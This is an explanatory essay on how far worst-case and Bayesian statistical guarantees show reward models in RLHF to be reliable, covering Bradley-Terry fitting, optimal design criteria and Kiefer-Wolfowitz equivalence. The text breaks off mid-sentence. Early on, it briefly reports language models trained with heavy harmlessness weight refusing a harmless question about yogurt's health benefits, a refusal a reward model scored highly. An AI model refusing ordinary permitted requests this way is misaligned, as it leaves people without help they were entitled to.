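# What worst-case guarantees can and cannot tell us about reward model reliability

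## Reward models and the form of a statistical guarantee

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring how good the response is. Developers of large language models learn this function from preference data, which record which of two responses to the same prompt a labeller preferred. They then use the scores to train a language model or to choose among its outputs. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides it into three stages: training a pretrained model to imitate human-written answers, learning a reward model from the preference data, and optimising the language model towards high-scoring responses.

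Developers need the middle stage because nobody can write the reward down. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats text generation as a standard decision problem in which the state is the text so far and an action is the next token (a word or part of one), but the reward is missing. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, while a summary or a piece of advice has no such result. People also tend to find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

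Errors in a reward model's scores lead to errors in the behaviour of the language model trained on them. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), language models trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training scored such refusals highly, while a second reward model, not used in training, marked them down. Anyone relying on the first reward model would have wanted to know beforehand how far to trust it. Statisticians have long offered guarantees of roughly this kind: if the data are collected in a certain way, the estimate will be off by no more than a certain amount. How useful such a guarantee is for a reward model depends on its exact terms.

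### From comparisons to scores

The usual link between rewards and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$ and $y'$ with rewards $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y')$,

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

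Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The better response's chance rises to 73% when the rewards differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 95% when they differ by 3. Adding 5 to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level of a reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends the model because it is simple to fit, though it does not capture every reason preferences vary.

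Most of the theory adds a second assumption, that the reward is linear:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y).$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of features and $\theta$ is the unknown list of weights. The features typically come from the language model itself, by removing its last layer and reading off the internal representation underneath. That representation has 4,096 entries in the model LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B. Write $x_i$ for the features of the winning response in comparison $i$ minus those of the losing one. Maximum likelihood then picks the weights under which the observed labels were most probable:

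$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma(\theta^\top x_i).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, which is why statisticians can say so much about it.

Real reward models are usually more complex than a linear function of fixed features. Developers often train the whole network rather than only the last layer, so the features change during fitting. Some newer systems, including the one in *RightDiff* (2026), are generative, meaning that a language model produces a judgement on the pair instead of just a score. A theorem about linear rewards on fixed features therefore applies to a simplified version of these systems, although researchers also fit that version to real data.

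Developers use the fitted reward $\hat r$ in two main ways. In the first, they train the language model, which in this role carries the name of policy and the symbol $\pi$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The second term is a penalty, with strength $\tau$, for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that the training started from. The second use is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy stays unchanged, produces N responses, and returns the one with the highest score. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds data filtering and automated evaluation to these uses.

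### Three responses and twelve labels

Labels cost money, so developers have to choose which comparisons to have labelled and how often to label each one. This choice is called a design. According to *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024), developers typically sample several responses per prompt and send a random two of them to the labellers.

Suppose there is one prompt with three responses, A, B and C, and a budget of twelve labels. Since only differences matter, set C's reward to zero and let $\theta=(r_A,r_B)$. A comparison of A with B has the difference vector $x=(1,-1)$, a comparison of B with C has $(0,1)$, and a comparison of A with C has $(1,0)$. The information matrix summarises how precisely a design lets each direction of $\theta$ be estimated. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the contribution of a single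 comparison as

$$p(1-p)\,xx^\top,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. Contributions from separate comparisons add up.

One design might spend ten labels on A against B and two on B against C. Another might spend four on each pair. If the three rewards are in fact equal, then $p(1-p)=\tfrac14$ throughout, and the two matrices are

$$I_{\text{lopsided}}=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&-2.5\\-2.5&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad I_{\text{even}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

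Inverting them gives the approximate variance of each estimated reward difference. (The approximation is a large-sample one, and twelve labels is a small sample, so the figures are only illustrative.)

| Estimated difference | Lopsided design | Even design |
|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| B minus C | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| A minus C | 2.40 | 0.67 |

These variances are an example of risk. A loss measures how bad an estimate or decision is when the truth is $\theta$. Here, the loss is the squared error in a reward difference. The risk is the loss averaged over all the labels the labeller might have given, and it depends on the design, the estimator, and $\theta$.

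The lopsided design is better at telling A from B but much worse at every comparison involving C. If all twelve labels compared A with B, the information matrix would have no inverse, and the data would not constrain C's position at all. The comparisons have to link all the responses, directly or through a chain. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines a version of this condition on real data, using a linear reward on frozen features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. How well the training comparisons connected to the test distribution partly explained accuracy, but the best-connected dataset, SHP, gave lower accuracy than UltraFeedback, which produced larger reward gaps. UltraFeedback may also have had an advantage because the test pairs came from it.

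The factor $p(1-p)$ also matters. It peaks at one quarter when the two responses are evenly matched and falls to about 0.05 when one wins 95% of the time, so it takes more than five such lopsided comparisons to provide as much information as one even comparison. *RightDiff* uses a similar intuition in one stage of training, keeping only those already labelled pairs that the model judges correctly in two to six of eight attempts. Because $p$ depends on the unknown rewards, the best design does too, and the designer has to either guard against every possible $\theta$ or guess which values are likely.

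### The parts of a guarantee

Statistical guarantees about reward models mostly share one form. For every parameter $\theta^*$ in a class $\mathcal C$,

$$P_{\theta^*}\big(\mathrm{error}(\hat\theta,\theta^*)\le\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

In words: whichever member of the class is the truth, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error is at most $\varepsilon$. A much-used instance comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They proved that for maximum likelihood on $n$ comparisons with $d$ features, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

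$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the comparisons in the data, $\lambda$ is a small positive constant, $\gamma$ is a lower bound on $p(1-p)$, and $C$ is a constant whose value the theorem does not specify.

The class consists of rewards that are linear in known features, with a weight vector of length at most $B$. If the true reward is outside this class, the theorem gives no guarantee.

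Zhu and colleagues hold the compared pairs fixed and let only the labels vary, according to the Bradley-Terry model. The probability $1-\delta$ is therefore the share of hypothetical repetitions of the labelling in which the bound would hold. It is not the probability that this particular reward model is good, and it is only as trustworthy as the assumption that labellers behave as the Bradley-Terry model describes.

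The error is a weighted distance, $\|v\|_M=\sqrt{v^\top M v}$, with weights that come from the data. A mistake in a direction that the comparisons rarely covered therefore adds little to the error. This weighting is natural mathematically, but it matters a great deal for anyone who wants to optimise against the reward.

The last part of the guarantee is an assumption about how the data are collected. The proof assumes that, given the pairs, the labelling errors are independent and have mean zero. If a team looks at the first thousand labels before choosing the next thousand pairs, the proof no longer applies as written, and the team needs a different argument.

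Because $C$ is unspecified, the theorem tells us how fast the error shrinks (quadrupling the labels halves the main term) but not how large it is today. Scheid and colleagues prove a similar lemma with the constants filled in. For the three responses and the even design, with $\delta=0.05$ and their regularisation constant set to 1, the lemma limits the weighted error to about 91, which allows an error of up to about 41 in ordinary distance. But their class contains only weights of length at most 1, so the true and estimated weights can never be more than 2 apart. The bound is therefore vacuous, meaning that it is true but weaker than what was known without any data. It would take roughly 11,000 labels on these three responses to bring it below 2. This is not a flaw in the proof, because the lemma is a step in an argument about rates, where constants matter little, but it is a reason to calculate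 a theorem's bound before relying on it.

### Worst case and average

Risk varies with the unknown $\theta$, and two procedures will usually each be better somewhere. To choose between them one has to boil the risk function down to a single number. Abraham Wald set out the framework for doing so. MacTutor's *Abraham Wald* describes a 1939 paper in which he treated estimation and hypothesis testing as special cases of one decision problem, and defined both of the rules that statisticians still argue over. Write $R(s,\theta)$ for the risk of a procedure $s$, which may include the choice of design. In the notation of textbook treatments such as Simon Fraser University's *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods*, the rules are, up to a change of letters,

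$$\text{minimax:}\quad \min_s\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta}R(s,\theta)\qquad\qquad \text{Bayes:}\quad \min_s\int R(s,\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The minimax rule chooses the option whose worst result over a stated set of possibilities $\Theta$ is least bad. The Bayes rule chooses the option with the lowest Bayes risk, which is the expected loss averaged over a prior distribution $\pi$ on the unknown parameter $\theta$. (Here $\pi$ is a prior, not a policy.) In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) proved that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions, using results about two-person zero-sum games. The statistician chooses a procedure, and an opponent chooses the $\theta$ that makes the expected loss largest.

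The minimax value is an upper bound on a minimax procedure's risk at every point of $\Theta$, however improbable, and we don't have to justify a prior to use it. The bound doesn't apply outside $\Theta$, and Wald's theory assumes that $\Theta$ contains the true parameter. A Bayes risk averages the risk over a prior, so it can be low even when the risk at some particular $\theta$ is very high, provided the prior gives that $\theta$ little weight.

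The minimax and Bayesian rules can favor different designs, as the two designs above show. Suppose we don't know whether the difference that matters later will be A minus B, because those two are the contenders, or A minus C. The lopsided design has risk 0.40 in the first case and 2.40 in the second, while the even design has risk 0.67 in both. The even design is therefore the minimax choice. A Bayesian who is 90% sure that A and B are the contenders calculates an average risk of 0.60 for the lopsided design and prefers it. At 80%, that average rises to 0.80, and the Bayesian prefers the even design. Neither the minimax choice nor the Bayesian one is a mistake. At 90%, the Bayesian gets a slightly lower average risk but accepts more than three times the even design's risk if the 10% case occurs.

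The guarantees in the previous section are worst-case guarantees because they hold for every parameter in the class. Some criteria for choosing designs are also worst-case, such as G-optimality, which minimises the largest prediction variance.

### Three things "reliable" can mean

A claim that a reward model is reliable may be about its parameter, its predictions, or the policy that results from it.

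For the parameter, the question is how close $\hat\theta$ is to $\theta^*$, and the bounds above answer it in their weighted distance. For predictions, the standard measure is accuracy on comparisons that the model did not see in training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines it as the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one, with ties counting half. For the policy, the question is regret: the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. If $\hat y(x)$ is the response with the highest learned score and $y^*(x)$ the one with the highest true reward, Zhu and colleagues measure

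$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[r_{\theta^*}(x,y^*(x))-r_{\theta^*}(x,\hat y(x))\big].$$

This is an average over prompts. Scheid and colleagues instead take the maximum over prompts, which is a stricter standard because one badly handled prompt is enough to fail it.

A good result on one measure does not guarantee good results on the others. Multiplying every learned reward by ten leaves the accuracy unchanged but makes the parameter badly wrong and the predicted probabilities far too confident. A model with a perfect parameter can still have low accuracy. If two responses differ by 0.1 in true reward, the labeller picks the better one only 52.5% of the time, so no model can predict those labels much better than chance.

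Accuracy at predicting human preferences does not always show which reward model will work better for reinforcement learning. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) compares versions of the same reward model with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. The two were similarly accurate, but the larger one had a notable advantage when used for reinforcement learning.

Zhu and colleagues also constructed a case in which the parameter guarantee holds but the policy is still bad. One prompt has four responses, with true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The first two share a feature that the others lack. The labeller compares the first with the second $n-1$ times, and the second with the third once. In that single comparison, the worse response wins with a probability of about 27%. When it does, maximum likelihood gives the shared feature a positive weight, and the policy picks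 the first or second response, whose true reward is at least 1 below the best. More labels do not help, because the extra ones all go to the first pair. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every $n$ greater than 1.

Meanwhile, the weighted error keeps shrinking, because the direction that went wrong makes up only one comparison in $n$. The design lacks coverage, meaning how well the responses in the data represent those the optimised policy will or should produce. A held-out test drawn in the same way would not reveal the problem either, because it would consist almost entirely of comparisons between the first two responses and would never include the fourth.

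## Kiefer's criteria and what a minimax design guarantees

To exclude an allocation like the one in that four-response example in advance, a rule for choosing designs has to rank them. The information matrix alone does not provide a ranking, since neither of the two twelve-label designs above is better for every difference. Statisticians therefore reduce the matrix to a single number and look for the design with the best value. Jack Kiefer of Cornell University developed much of the theory for doing this. According to Amstat News (2020), more than 45 of the 100-odd items in his bibliography are on optimal design.

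### Four ways to score a design

The theory is simplest for ordinary linear regression. An experimenter picks a setting $x$ and observes $f(x)^\top\theta$ plus noise. Here $f(x)$ is a list of $k$ known functions, $\theta$ holds the $k$ unknown coefficients, and the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every setting. A design $\xi$ assigns a share $w_i$ of the $n$ observations to each setting $x_i$. Its information matrix, per observation and leaving out $\sigma^2$, is

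$$M(\xi)=\sum_i w_i\,f(x_i)f(x_i)^\top .$$

The variance of the predicted value at $x$ is then $\sigma^2/n$ times

$$d(x,\xi)=f(x)^\top M(\xi)^{-1}f(x),$$

which statisticians call the standardised variance. Four criteria are in common use, each with its own letter:

- D-optimality: make the determinant of $M$ as large as possible. The volume of the confidence region for $\theta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det M}$, so this makes the region as small as possible.
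- A-optimality: make the trace of $M^{-1}$ as small as possible. The trace is the sum of the coefficients' variances.
- E-optimality: make the largest eigenvalue of $M^{-1}$ as small as possible.
- G-optimality: make the largest value of $d(x,\xi)$, over all settings $x$ in the region of interest, as small as possible.

E and G are worst-case criteria. Wong (2011), in *Comparing Robust Properties of A, D, E and G-Optimal Designs*, writes both as the problem of finding the design that minimises

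$$\max_{t\in T}\ t^\top M(\xi)^{-1}t .$$

For E-optimality, $T$ contains every vector of length one, so the worst case is over all directions of the parameter. G-optimality restricts $T$ to the vectors $f(x)$, so its worst case is over predictions that someone might actually make. E-optimality therefore includes directions that are very hard to estimate even if they correspond to no prediction. Unlike D- and G-optimality, E-optimality also depends on the units of the features. Recording one feature in centimetres instead of metres can change the E-optimal design even though every prediction stays the same.

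Kiefer put D, A and E into one family. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $M$, the designer maximises

$$\Phi_p(M)=\Big(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k\lambda_j^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

This is a kind of average of the information in different directions. Setting $p=-1$ gives A-optimality, the limit as $p$ approaches 0 gives D-optimality, and the limit as $p$ goes to $-\infty$ gives E-optimality, which depends only on the smallest eigenvalue. Lowering $p$ therefore gives more weight to the direction with the least information. G-optimality is not in the family because it depends on which predictions matter as well as on $M$.

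The criteria can lead to different designs even in a small problem. For a quadratic curve, $\theta_0+\theta_1x+\theta_2x^2$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, the best designs for all four criteria use only the settings −1, 0 and 1, but in different proportions.

| Shares at −1, 0, 1 | Optimal for | $\det M$ | Trace of $M^{-1}$ | Largest eigenvalue of $M^{-1}$ | Largest $d(x,\xi)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
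| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | D and G | 0.148 | 9.00 | 6.84 | 3.00 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | A | 0.125 | 8.00 | 5.24 | 4.00 |
| 1/5, 3/5, 1/5 | E | 0.096 | 8.33 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The E-optimal and G-optimal designs both protect against a worst case, yet the E-optimal design gives the worst predictions of the three. The term "minimax" is therefore not very informative unless we know what the maximum is taken over.

Wong made the same comparison for polynomials of degree two to eight, using efficiencies. A design with an efficiency of 0.5 needs twice as many observations to match the best design on that criterion. D-optimal designs had A-efficiencies of about 0.83 and E-efficiencies of about 0.73. A-optimal designs had a G-efficiency of 0.75 for the quadratic but only 0.42 for degree eight, where they would need about 2.4 times as many observations as a G-optimal design to make the worst prediction equally precise.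 Wong concludes that experimenters should use G-optimality sparingly, since most designs chosen for other reasons do badly on it. I am inclined to conclude instead that good average precision gives little protection to anyone who fears a single bad prediction.

### The equivalence theorem

D and G share a row in that table because Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that three statements about any design are equivalent: it maximises $\det M(\xi)$; it minimises the largest $d(x,\xi)$; and its largest $d(x,\xi)$ equals $k$, the number of parameters. D-optimality is therefore also a worst-case criterion for predictions, even though it looks like an average over directions.

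The proof is short, and the lecture notes by Sagnol (2014), in *Kiefer-Wolfowitz Equivalence Theorem, Duality*, set it out in two steps. The first step takes any design and averages the standardised variance over the design's own settings:

$$\sum_i w_i\,d(x_i,\xi)=\operatorname{tr}\Big(M^{-1}\sum_i w_i f(x_i)f(x_i)^\top\Big)=\operatorname{tr}(I)=k .$$

Since the average is $k$, the maximum is at least $k$. No design, however clever, can get below that floor.

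The second step takes a D-optimal design and moves a small share $\alpha$ of the observations to some setting $x$. The logarithm of the determinant changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log\det\big[(1-\alpha)M+\alpha f(x)f(x)^\top\big]\Big|_{\alpha=0}=d(x,\xi)-k .$$

The determinant is already as large as possible, so this rate cannot be positive, and $d(x,\xi)\le k$ at every $x$. The D-optimal design therefore attains the lower bound $k$ on the maximum of $d(x,\xi)$ over $x$, which makes it G-optimal. Conversely, because $\log\det$ is concave, any design that is not D-optimal can be improved in some direction, so $d(x,\xi)$ exceeds $k$ at some $x$.

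This gives experimenters a way to certify a design. Kiefer and Wolfowitz suggest guessing the general form of the answer, maximising the determinant over the few numbers left open, and then checking that $d(x,\xi)$ never exceeds $k$. For the quadratic with one third of the observations at each of −1, 0 and 1,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&\tfrac23\\0&\tfrac23&0\\\tfrac23&0&\tfrac23\end{pmatrix},\qquad d(x,\xi)=3-4.5\,x^2(1-x^2).$$

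The subtracted term is never negative between −1 and 1, so the standardised variance is at most 3. This bound equals the number of parameters, so no other way of distributing observations over the interval can give a smaller maximum variance.

When a design fails the check, the result also shows how to improve it. Suppose an experimenter spreads the observations equally over −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The largest standardised variance is then 4.43, at the two ends, so more observations should go there. Some algorithms find optimal designs by repeating this correction. The ratio $k/\max_x d(x,\xi)$, here $3/4.43$ or 68%, is the design's G-efficiency and also a lower bound on its D-efficiency, which is 84% in this example. The experimenter can calculate this bound without knowing the optimal design.

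Kiefer later extended the approach in *Two More Criteria Equivalent to D-Optimality of Designs* (1962), which added two minimax criteria for estimating a whole curve, and in *General Equivalence Theory for Optimum Designs (Approximate Theory)* (1974), which derived corresponding checks for a wide class of criteria, including E-optimality.

In linear regression, a G-optimal design guarantees that no prediction in the region has a variance above $\sigma^2k/n$. This bound holds for every $\theta$ because $d(x,\xi)$ does not depend on $\theta$. It does not extend beyond the region. At $x=2$, the standardised variance of the certified quadratic design is 57, compared with a maximum of 3 inside the region. If the true curve is not a quadratic, predictions can also be inaccurate even where their variance is small.

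### Whole numbers of observations

The theorem lets the shares $w_i$ take any value. Statisticians call such a design approximate, and call a design exact if it assigns a whole number of observations to each setting. The approximate design with one third of the observations at each setting is also exact when there are twelve observations, because each setting gets four, but no exact design matches it when there are only four in total.

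Atkinson's *Randomisation, Replication, Response Surfaces and Rosemary* gives the D- and G-optimal designs for a quadratic with $n=4$. The D-optimal design uses −1, 0 and 1 and repeats one of them. The G-optimal design uses four different settings, placed symmetrically. If the outer two are at −1 and 1, the best positions for the inner two are about −0.49 and 0.49. The largest standardised variance is 4.00 for the D-optimal design and 3.62 for the G-optimal one, and neither reaches the floor of 3. The determinants are 0.125 and 0.090, respectively. Because the two criteria favour different designs, the experimenter has to decide which criterion matters.

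The disagreement shrinks as $n$ grows. Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that rounding an optimal approximate design worsens either criterion by a factor of only about $1+c/n$, for some constant $c$, but $c$ depends on how many settings the design uses. Their general limit on that number is 6 for the quadratic and about 8.4 million for a model with 4,096 features, the size of the representation in LLaMA 7B. An optimal design may need far fewer, but a team with fifty thousand labels cannot assume that rounding is harmless.

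### From Smith to the 1959 discussion

Kirstine Smith, a Danish statistician working with Karl Pearson in London, published the quadratic design in 1918, four decades before Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved their theorem. Lohr recounts in *Kirstine Smith, Statistical Pioneer* that Smith wanted a limited number of observations to give the "maximum amount of knowledge" about a polynomial. Smith took this to mean minimising the largest standard deviation of any predicted value, a criterion now called G-optimality, and derived the optimal designs for polynomials of degree one to six.

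Smith also saw that these designs cannot reveal whether the true curve has a different shape from the one assumed. The optimal design for a polynomial of degree $m$ has exactly $m+1$ settings, which is just enough to fit the curve. For a straight line, half the observations go to each end, so the experimenter would not notice a bend in the middle. As a compromise, Smith suggested spreading the observations evenly over the whole range, with extra clusters at the ends. Hardly anyone took up the work for the next forty years.

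Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz approached the problem through Wald's decision theory. In their 1959 paper, *Optimum Designs in Regression Problems*, they represented designs as probability distributions and found the best ones by solving a two-person game. For estimating the $x^3$ coefficient of a cubic on the interval from −1 to 1, the best design puts one sixth of the observations at each end and one third at each of −0.5 and 0.5. Designs with equal numbers of observations at equally spaced settings need over 38% more observations for the same precision.

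The same year, Kiefer presented a long paper on optimal designs to the Royal Statistical Society. In it, he claimed that the classical balanced designs are not optimal for testing hypotheses. In *Introduction to Kiefer (1959)*, Wynn (1992) describes the meeting as "a clash of statistical cultures". Atkinson reports that K. D. Tocher, who proposed the vote of thanks, said Kiefer had shown "just how useful mathematics is in the theory of design". Kiefer replied that a large share of the comments came from "a careless reading of my paper". George Box, who would argue that errors from a wrong model can matter more than variance, did not comment.

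Jerome Sacks wrote a doctoral thesis under Kiefer. In *After 50+ Years in Statistics, An Exchange* (Sacks and Ylvisaker, 2012), Sacks recalls with some irony an overly optimistic hope that decision theory would settle the philosophical and practical disputes of statistics. The equivalence theorem did settle one question completely, but only for models where the precision of an observation does not depend on the unknown parameter.

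### Why preference data are harder

Preference data do not meet that condition, because the information from each comparison includes a factor $p(1-p)$ that depends on the rewards we are using the labels to estimate. At a reward gap of 5, the better response wins 99.3% of the time and the factor is about 0.0066. When both responses are equally likely to win, the factor is 0.25, so one label on such a pair provides as much information as about 38 labels on pairs with a gap of 5.

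If all rewards are equal, the theorem applies unchanged, and the largest variance of a reward difference under the best design is $4k/n$. For three responses ($k=2$) and twelve labels ($n=12$), that is $4\times2/12=0.67$. The even design achieves this value, so no other allocation has a smaller worst-case variance.

Suppose instead that A and B are equally good but C is 5 lower. With the same even design, the approximate variance of A minus C rises from 0.67 to 19, and nobody could have told the two cases apart before collecting labels. Even this variance understates the problem, because C would lose all eight of its comparisons about 95% of the time. Maximum likelihood would then have no finite estimate of the gap, since a larger gap always fits the labels better. This may not matter to a team that only wants the best of the three responses, but it may matter to someone who uses the scores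 in training, because the size of the gap affects the objective.

D- and G-optimality also come apart. The theorem assumes equal noise at every setting, and the usual way to apply it to a logistic model is to replace $x$ by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,x$. A D-optimal design then minimises the largest value of

$$p(1-p)\;x^\top M^{-1}x ,$$

which is not the variance of a reward difference. The factor $p(1-p)$ almost removes lopsided pairs from the worst case. With C 5 lower, the D-optimal design has six labels on A against B and three on each of the other pairs, and the variance of A minus C is 25, higher than under the even design. To make the largest variance as small as possible, the team should instead put one label on A against B and eleven on comparisons with C. The variance is still 14.8. "D-optimal" is therefore not a worst-case guarantee about reward differences in a Bradley-Terry model, although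 it is one about predictions in linear regression.

Bradley and Terry's 1952 article, which gave the model its name, did not address which pairs to compare. Bailey and Atkinson add "No implications for design" to their summary of it in *A history of the design of experiments*, which includes an annotated list of articles from the journal *Biometrika*.

### Designing without knowing the rewards

The remedies are easiest to compare when only one reward is unknown. Suppose a team has reference responses with known rewards $x$ and wants to estimate the reward $\theta$ of a new response. A reference with reward $x$ beats the new response with probability $\sigma(x-\theta)$. *Maximin and Bayesian optimal designs for regression models* (Dette, Haines and Imhof, 2003) uses this one-parameter logistic model as an example. Each label is most informative when $x=\theta$, so the team would need to know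 $\theta$ already to choose the best reference.

Say the team has 1,000 labels and believes that $\theta$ is between −3 and 3. The efficiencies below are relative to the ideal reference, and those for the two-stage design are approximate.

| Design | Efficiency if $\theta=0$ | Efficiency if $\theta=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| All labels against a reference at 0 | 100% | 18% |
| Half against a reference at −2, half against one at 2 | 42% | 41% |
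| 100 labels against a reference at 0, then 900 against one at the estimated $\theta$ | 99% | 87% |

The design in the top row is locally optimal. Herman Chernoff proposed in 1953 that experimenters make a best guess at the unknown parameter and use the design that would be optimal if the guess were right. Dette and colleagues call this approach simple and elegant, but warn that such designs can be highly inefficient when the guess is wrong. Here, a guess that is off by 1 loses about a fifth of the information, a guess off by 3 loses more than four fifths, and a guess off by 5 loses 97%.

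Sequential designs use early labels to improve the guess of $\theta$. The two-stage design in the table does well at both values because a rough first estimate is good enough. If $\theta=3$, the estimate from the first hundred labels is typically off by about 0.5, and a reference that far from $\theta$ is still about 94% efficient. But the first stage can fail. If $\theta$ were 5, outside the range the team had in mind, there would be about a 50% chance that all hundred labels favour the new response, and the team would then have no finite estimate for choosing the next reference.

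The aim of the comparisons can matter as much as their precision. A knockout tournament is a sequential design too, because earlier results determine who plays next. Bailey and Atkinson summarise a 1960 study in which W. A. Glenn compared six kinds of tournament. The simple knockout needed the fewest games to produce a winner, while a knockout with best-of-three matches gave the best player the highest chance of winning. Neither format would be good for estimating every difference between the players.

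The remaining option is to fix the design in advance and protect against every $\theta$ in a stated range. Dette and colleagues study the standardised maximin design, which makes the lowest efficiency over the range as high as possible:

$$\max_\xi\ \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \frac{\psi(\xi,\theta)}{\psi(\xi^*_\theta,\theta)} .$$

Here $\psi$ measures the information from a design and $\xi^*_\theta$ is the best design for that particular $\theta$. Without the division, if one value of $\theta$ gave little information under every design, the criterion would select the locally optimal design for that value, regardless of how much information this lost at other values.

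For a range from $-a$ to $a$, they find that a single reference at 0 is maximin as long as $a$ is at most $\ln(2+\sqrt3)$, or about 1.32. At that limit, its efficiency is never below two thirds. Over wider ranges, the labels have to be spread across several references. Between −3 and 3, the design in the middle row of the table guarantees an efficiency of about 41%, compared with 18% for the single reference.

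A guarantee over a wider range of rewards is safer because it assumes less, but no choice of references can keep it high over a very wide range. A single reference has efficiency $4p(1-p)$, and the area under that curve as a function of $\theta$ is 4. The average efficiency of any fixed design over a range of width $2a$ is therefore at most $2/a$, and its minimum cannot be higher than its average. For rewards between −10 and 10, the guarantee cannot exceed 20%.

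Such a guarantee is relative to the best available design, which may be poor. When C was 5 below A and B, the best allocation of twelve labels gave a variance of 14.8. A design with 80% efficiency would have a variance of 18.5, so despite its high efficiency it would be of little use to anyone who needed to know the gap.

Dette and colleagues prove that a maximin design is also the Bayesian design for the least favourable prior, which is concentrated on the values of $\theta$ where the efficiency is lowest. So although the designer states only a range of rewards, the design matches a specific judgement about which rewards are likely. In the single-reference case, this prior puts half its weight on $-a$ and half on $a$, so the maximin design is the same one a Bayesian would choose if certain that the new response is at one extreme or the other.

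## Bayesian design and its dependence on the prior

A maximin designer adopts a prior implicitly, while a Bayesian designer states one openly, based on earlier experiments or judgement. The Bayesian can then calculate the probability, given the observed labels, that a particular reward model is off by more than a certain amount, which a worst-case guarantee cannot provide. That probability is only as reliable as the prior and the statistical model used to calculate it.

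### Lindley's scheme

The British statistician Dennis Lindley treated an experiment and the decision that follows it as a single problem. Chaloner and Verdinelli, in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, use this scheme to organise the whole field. The experimenter chooses a design $\xi$, sees data $y$, takes an action $d$, and receives a utility $U(d,\theta,\xi,y)$ that depends on the unknown truth $\theta$. (A utility is a loss with the sign reversed.)

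To find the best design, the experimenter works backwards. For each data set that might come in, Bayes's rule gives the posterior distribution of $\theta$, and the experimenter finds the action with the highest expected utility under it. The next step is to average that utility over all possible data sets, weighted by how probable each one is under the prior and the design. The best design has the highest average:

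$$U(\xi)=\int \max_d\Big[\int U(d,\theta,\xi,y)\,p(\theta\mid y,\xi)\,d\theta\Big]\,p(y\mid\xi)\,dy .$$

Suppose a team has to deploy response A or response B and can buy one label first. The team believes with 70% probability that A's reward is 2 higher than B's, and with 30% probability that it is 2 lower. Without the label, the team deploys A, for an expected advantage over B of $0.7\times2-0.3\times2=0.8$. A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the better response 88% of the time. A label for A raises the probability that A is better to 95%, while a label for B lowers it to 24%, so the team deploys B instead. Averaged over both outcomes, the deployed response has an expected advantage over B of 1.16, so the label raises the expected reward by 0.36.

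If the team had started at 90%, a label for B would lower the probability only to 55%. The team would deploy A whatever the labeller said, so the label would be worth nothing for this decision.

### Expected information gain

Experimenters often don't know which decisions their estimates will feed into. For such cases Lindley proposed in 1956 to measure how much the data can be expected to reduce uncertainty about $\theta$. With uncertainty measured by the entropy $H[p]=-\int p\log p$, the expected information gain is

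$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)=H\big[p(\theta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\mid\xi}\,H\big[p(\theta\mid y,\xi)\big].$$

This equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between posterior and prior, which measures how far the data will typically move the experimenter's beliefs. In the example above, the label has an expected gain of 0.40 bits if the team starts at 70% and 0.19 bits if it starts at 90%. The label cannot change the decision in the second case, so a design can be informative without being useful for a given purpose.

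In the normal linear model, expected information gain has a simple form. Let the prior for the $k$ coefficients be normal with covariance $\sigma^2R^{-1}$. The matrix $R$ is the prior precision, and it is measured in observations: an entry of 10 on the diagonal means that the prior is worth ten direct observations of that coefficient. Precisions add, so after $n$ observations with information matrix $nM$ the posterior covariance is $\sigma^2(nM+R)^{-1}$. The entropy of a normal distribution with covariance $S$ is $\tfrac12\log\det S$ plus a constant, which gives

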